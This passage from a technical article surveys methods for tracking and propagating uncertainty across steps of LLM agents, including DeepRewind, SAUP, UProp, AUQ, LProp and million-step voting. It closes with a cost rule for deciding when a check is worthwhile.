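| Distracts from it | 61.2% | 83.4% | 15.3% | 19.0% |

The planted evidence reduced recall less in agents with DeepRewind. When the researchers instead made the agent start from the least plausible of five hypotheses, later evidence overturned 46.4 per cent of the original agent's commitments and 20.2 per cent of DeepRewind's.

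They also switched parts of the design on and off. These results are for GPT-4o, with recall from the first benchmark.

| Version | Recall | Commitments later overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Graph only | 16.3% | 31.5% |
| Graph and predictions, neither used | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback, no gate | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Gate, no rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Gate and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

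Recording dependencies made almost no difference until the software acted on them. Most of the benefit came from the gate, which holds a commitment back. The rollback, the part closest to Doyle's system, added 1.6 points of recall by itself and 0.6 on top of the gate. None of the six versions used a simpler gate, such as a rule that every claim needs two independent sources, so the elaborate score may not be necessary.

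Nobody has tested whether GPT-4o's predictions are accurate, because the benchmarks don't include the correct consequences of a commitment. Using other models to make the predictions changed recall only slightly, to between 18.8 and 20.1 per cent. The graph was also incomplete in some runs, so the rollback left in place a conclusion it should have removed.

### One score for a whole run

Several methods carry a number forward instead of a graph. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty Uᵢ of each of N steps into a single score:

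U = √((1/N) × Σ(WᵢUᵢ)²).

Uᵢ comes from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The weight Wᵢ is larger when the agent seems to have drifted from the question or when an action and its result don't match. Squaring gives a single doubtful step more influence on the score. If nine steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 0.9, all with equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.18 but this score is 0.30.

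Dividing by the number of steps, N, removes the effect of run length from the score. A run of a hundred steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, gets the same score as a run of one such step, although the longer run is far more likely to contain an error. The score can help rank runs by risk, but it is not the probability that a run is correct.

The method ranked some models' answers well. On StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B's wrong answers scored higher than its right ones 78 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best single-step method. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the improvement was less than one point. Learning the weights also required hand-labelled runs.

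Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For an earlier decision X and a current decision Y,

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y),

where H is entropy. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is fixed, and I(X; Y) is the part that comes from not knowing how X will turn out.

Suppose the agent would blame the file in 80 per cent of runs and the script in 20 per cent, and would then always choose the matching repair. Within any one run the choice of repair looks certain, so H(Y | X), the entropy of the repair given the diagnosis, is zero. Across runs the repair has an entropy of 0.72 bits, all inherited from the diagnosis. UProp estimates this inherited part by sampling alternative decisions at each step, and it improved the ranking of right and wrong answers by 2.3 to 11 per cent over single-step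 methods. But because UProp measures variation, an agent that makes the same wrong diagnosis in every run appears certain.

### Calibrated steps in a miscalibrated run

A simpler approach would be to ask the agent for a probability at each step and multiply them. This can fail even if every probability is calibrated, meaning that steps with a confidence of 0.9 succeed 90 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a coin. If two steps both succeed only when the coin lands heads, a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is zero.

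For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both probabilities are 0.9 and their correlation is 0.5, the joint probability is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. As in the hundred-step plan, multiplying probabilities is safe only when each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that a step was more likely to succeed when the earlier ones had. Multiplying average step success rates therefore underestimated the success rate of the whole run. Because this positive correlation makes the product too low, it cannot explain why the product of an agent's stated confidences would be far above its actual success rate. In that case, the stated confidences themselves may be too high. In runs of up to 50 steps, they did not consistently predict success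 better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Estimating a single probability of success for the whole run avoids multiplying probabilities across steps. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduce each run to 48 numbers, such as how the model's confidence in its words changed between steps, and use runs with known outcomes to learn how these numbers relate to success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.031 with this method, compared with 0.656 for the model's stated confidence.

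The method was much worse at picking out successful runs than at calibration. It ranked a success above a failure 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for stated confidence. On an exam that agents mostly fail, giving nearly every run a low probability of success is enough for good calibration, but a developer deciding which conclusion to recheck needs an accurate ranking.

### Reconsidering when confidence is low

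*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents AUQ, a method in which the agent states its confidence and the reason for any doubt at each step. Both remain in its context, and they can change the rest of the run, which a score at the end cannot. When the confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the agent rereads its stated doubt and proposes a new action three times. AUQ scores each distinct action by adding the confidences of the proposals for it and dividing by three.

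For example, if one proposal is to import the file again with a confidence of 0.9 and two are to inspect the script with 0.6 and 0.7, importing scores 0.30 and inspecting scores 0.43, so the agent prefers to inspect the script. If the winning score is still below the threshold, an agent that normally sees only its latest steps loads the full history and tries again. At a threshold of 0.8, this happens whenever the three proposals disagree, because two matching proposals out of three can score at most 0.67.

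With AUQ, keeping an agent's stated doubts in its context narrowed the gap between its final confidence and its success rate, even without reconsideration. On ALFWorld, the gap was 0.306 for an ordinary agent, 0.109 for one that kept its doubts, and 0.174 for one that also reconsidered. On a shopping benchmark, the gaps were 0.335, 0.185 and 0.188, respectively. But AUQ triggers reconsideration only when the agent reports doubt, so a confident mistake does not trigger it.

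### Passing on the rival answers

*LProp* describes a method that can revise a confident mistake. A handoff contains every answer still under consideration, each with its weight and part of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the answers' weights without changing the language model.

In one recorded case, Qwen3-8B answered a four-option statistics question. A separate derivation then reached the next step, and a check of that derivation followed.

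| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.916 |
| After the derivation | 0.005 | 0.769 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| After the check | 0.007 | 0.873 | 0.008 | 0.112 |

The correct answer, B, started at only 5 per cent. If the handoff had contained only "D", the next step would have had no record that B had been a candidate. An AUQ agent with a threshold of 0.9 would not have reconsidered at a stated confidence of 0.92.

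The researchers chose this case because it worked, but LProp also gave better answers than SAUP, UProp and AUQ in all eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions. SAUP and UProp do not revise answers, so the researchers gave each agent one chance to reconsider after seeing its score. With Qwen3-8B, LProp beat the best rival by 4.4 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and by 0.3 points on mathematics. It also processed 61 per cent less text than AUQ on average and 71 per cent less than UProp.

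A further test compared what the handoff contained. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct for Qwen3-8B.

| Passed on | BoolQ | StrategyQA | Mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new evidence | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Answers and weights | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Short text summary of the old evidence | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
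| Answers, weights and internal state | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Weights alone helped little outside BoolQ. By Bayes' theorem, accurate weights would be enough if the old and new evidence were independent given the answer. But parts of a single passage often have to be read together, so the next step also needs information about the old evidence. A summary of at most 128 tokens achieved most of LProp's gain, so such summaries are useful for agents that can exchange only text.

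The researchers constructed these handoffs. In BoolQ, for instance, they divided a passage into three parts and showed the first only to the sender and the other two only to the receiver. An ordinary agent can often go back to the original, so the handoff would matter less. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internal state, which companies that sell access to large models generally do not provide.

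LProp also cannot recover an answer that is not already on the list. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four attempts at each open question, it corrected 21 of 267 wrong answers. An agent cannot assign a weight to the possibility that a script is faulty if it has never thought of that possibility.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software settles each step before the next begins. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

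Each move used a new call to GPT-4.1 mini. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. No call included a long history, so the model had no record of mistakes to imitate.

The software collected answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

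pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless run.

| Chance of error per answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The researchers used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error. This took at least three calls for every move, more than three million in all. Longer tasks need few extra votes. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, raising k by one is enough for a task about a thousand times as long.

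Each call in this design treats the position it receives as certain. This is justified because, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and k = 3, the chance that a vote has chosen the wrong position is about one in a billion.

The steps have to be small because answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. With 100 moves per call and 99% accuracy per move, voting with the same k would cost about 2.7 times as much as with one move per call. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

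Voting also requires the errors to be largely independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two sets of answers from GPT-4.1 mini had no errors in common. In the full run, though, some moves were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong and that their errors were correlated, so they discarded those answers and asked again. If the model is more likely to be wrong than right at some step, voting lowers accuracy. When a single answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right (p = 0.4), a vote with k = 3 is right only 23 per cent of the time.

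Voting suits the puzzle better than it suits an investigation, because the puzzle's prompt contained the full strategy and every move had one correct answer. In an investigation, three calls that read the same log may all wrongly conclude that the file is damaged, whereas comparing the file with the shops' copy adds new evidence.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every step is expensive, so an agent needs a rule for choosing. Let ε be the chance that a claim is wrong, L the loss that would follow from relying on it if it is wrong, and C the cost of a check that always gives the right verdict. Without the check the expected loss is εL. With the check the agent pays C and avoids that loss. The check is therefore worthwhile when

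ε × L > C.

In the first sales example, ε was 0.2 and L was half the value of a correct report, so a check that took one command was worth a tenth of that value.

The loss usually grows with the number of later steps that depend on the claim. If n steps would need redoing at a cost of w each, and H is any harm that cannot be undone, then

L = nw + H.

Measure everything in steps of work, and suppose that a check costs as much as one step.

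| Claim | Chance of error | Dependent steps | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early diagnosis | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 steps | yes |
| Late guess about a format | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 steps | no |

The agent should check the early diagnosis, even though the late guess is eight times as likely to be wrong. A rule that triggers a check whenever confidence falls below 0.8 would make it check the late guess instead. If the late guess determined which database to delete, H would be large and the agent should check that guess too.

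DeepRewind's score also counts dependent items, up to seven, but it adds the count to the measures of doubt, whereas an expected loss multiplies the two. A claim with no rivals and no evidence against it scores at most 1/3, which is below the limit of 0.35, so it passes the gate even if a thousand later steps would depend on it. An error that later work would quickly expose causes less loss, so the factor 1 − T belongs in both rules.

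For a chain of routine steps, the same reasoning indicates how often to check. Suppose each check covers all the work since the last one, and an error spoils every step from where it occurs until the next check. With a check every n steps, an error spoils about n/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is roughly

C/n + εwn/2,

which is lowest when n = √(2C / (εw)). If a check costs as much as two steps and one step in a hundred goes wrong, the agent should check about every 20 steps.

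Real checks make mistakes too. If a check catches a share d of the errors, and wrongly rejects a share f of the true claims at a cost of F each, it is worthwhile when

εdL > C + (1 − ε)fF.

For the early diagnosis, a check that catches half of the errors prevents an expected loss of 1 step. If it also rejects one true claim in ten, and each false rejection wastes 10 steps, the right-hand side is 1.95 and the agent should skip the check. A second source for a stored fact or a trained verifier such as Scout may do better. Asking the same model to reread the same log may catch few errors.

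The rule's weak point is ε, the agent's estimate of the probability that a claim is wrong. An agent that is 99% confident when it should be 90% confident undervalues every check by a factor of ten, and an agent that has accepted the claim has set ε to zero. The number of dependent steps is easier to obtain because software that records dependencies can count them. When the agent's confidence is unreliable, a developer can start by checking the claims that the most later steps depend on.
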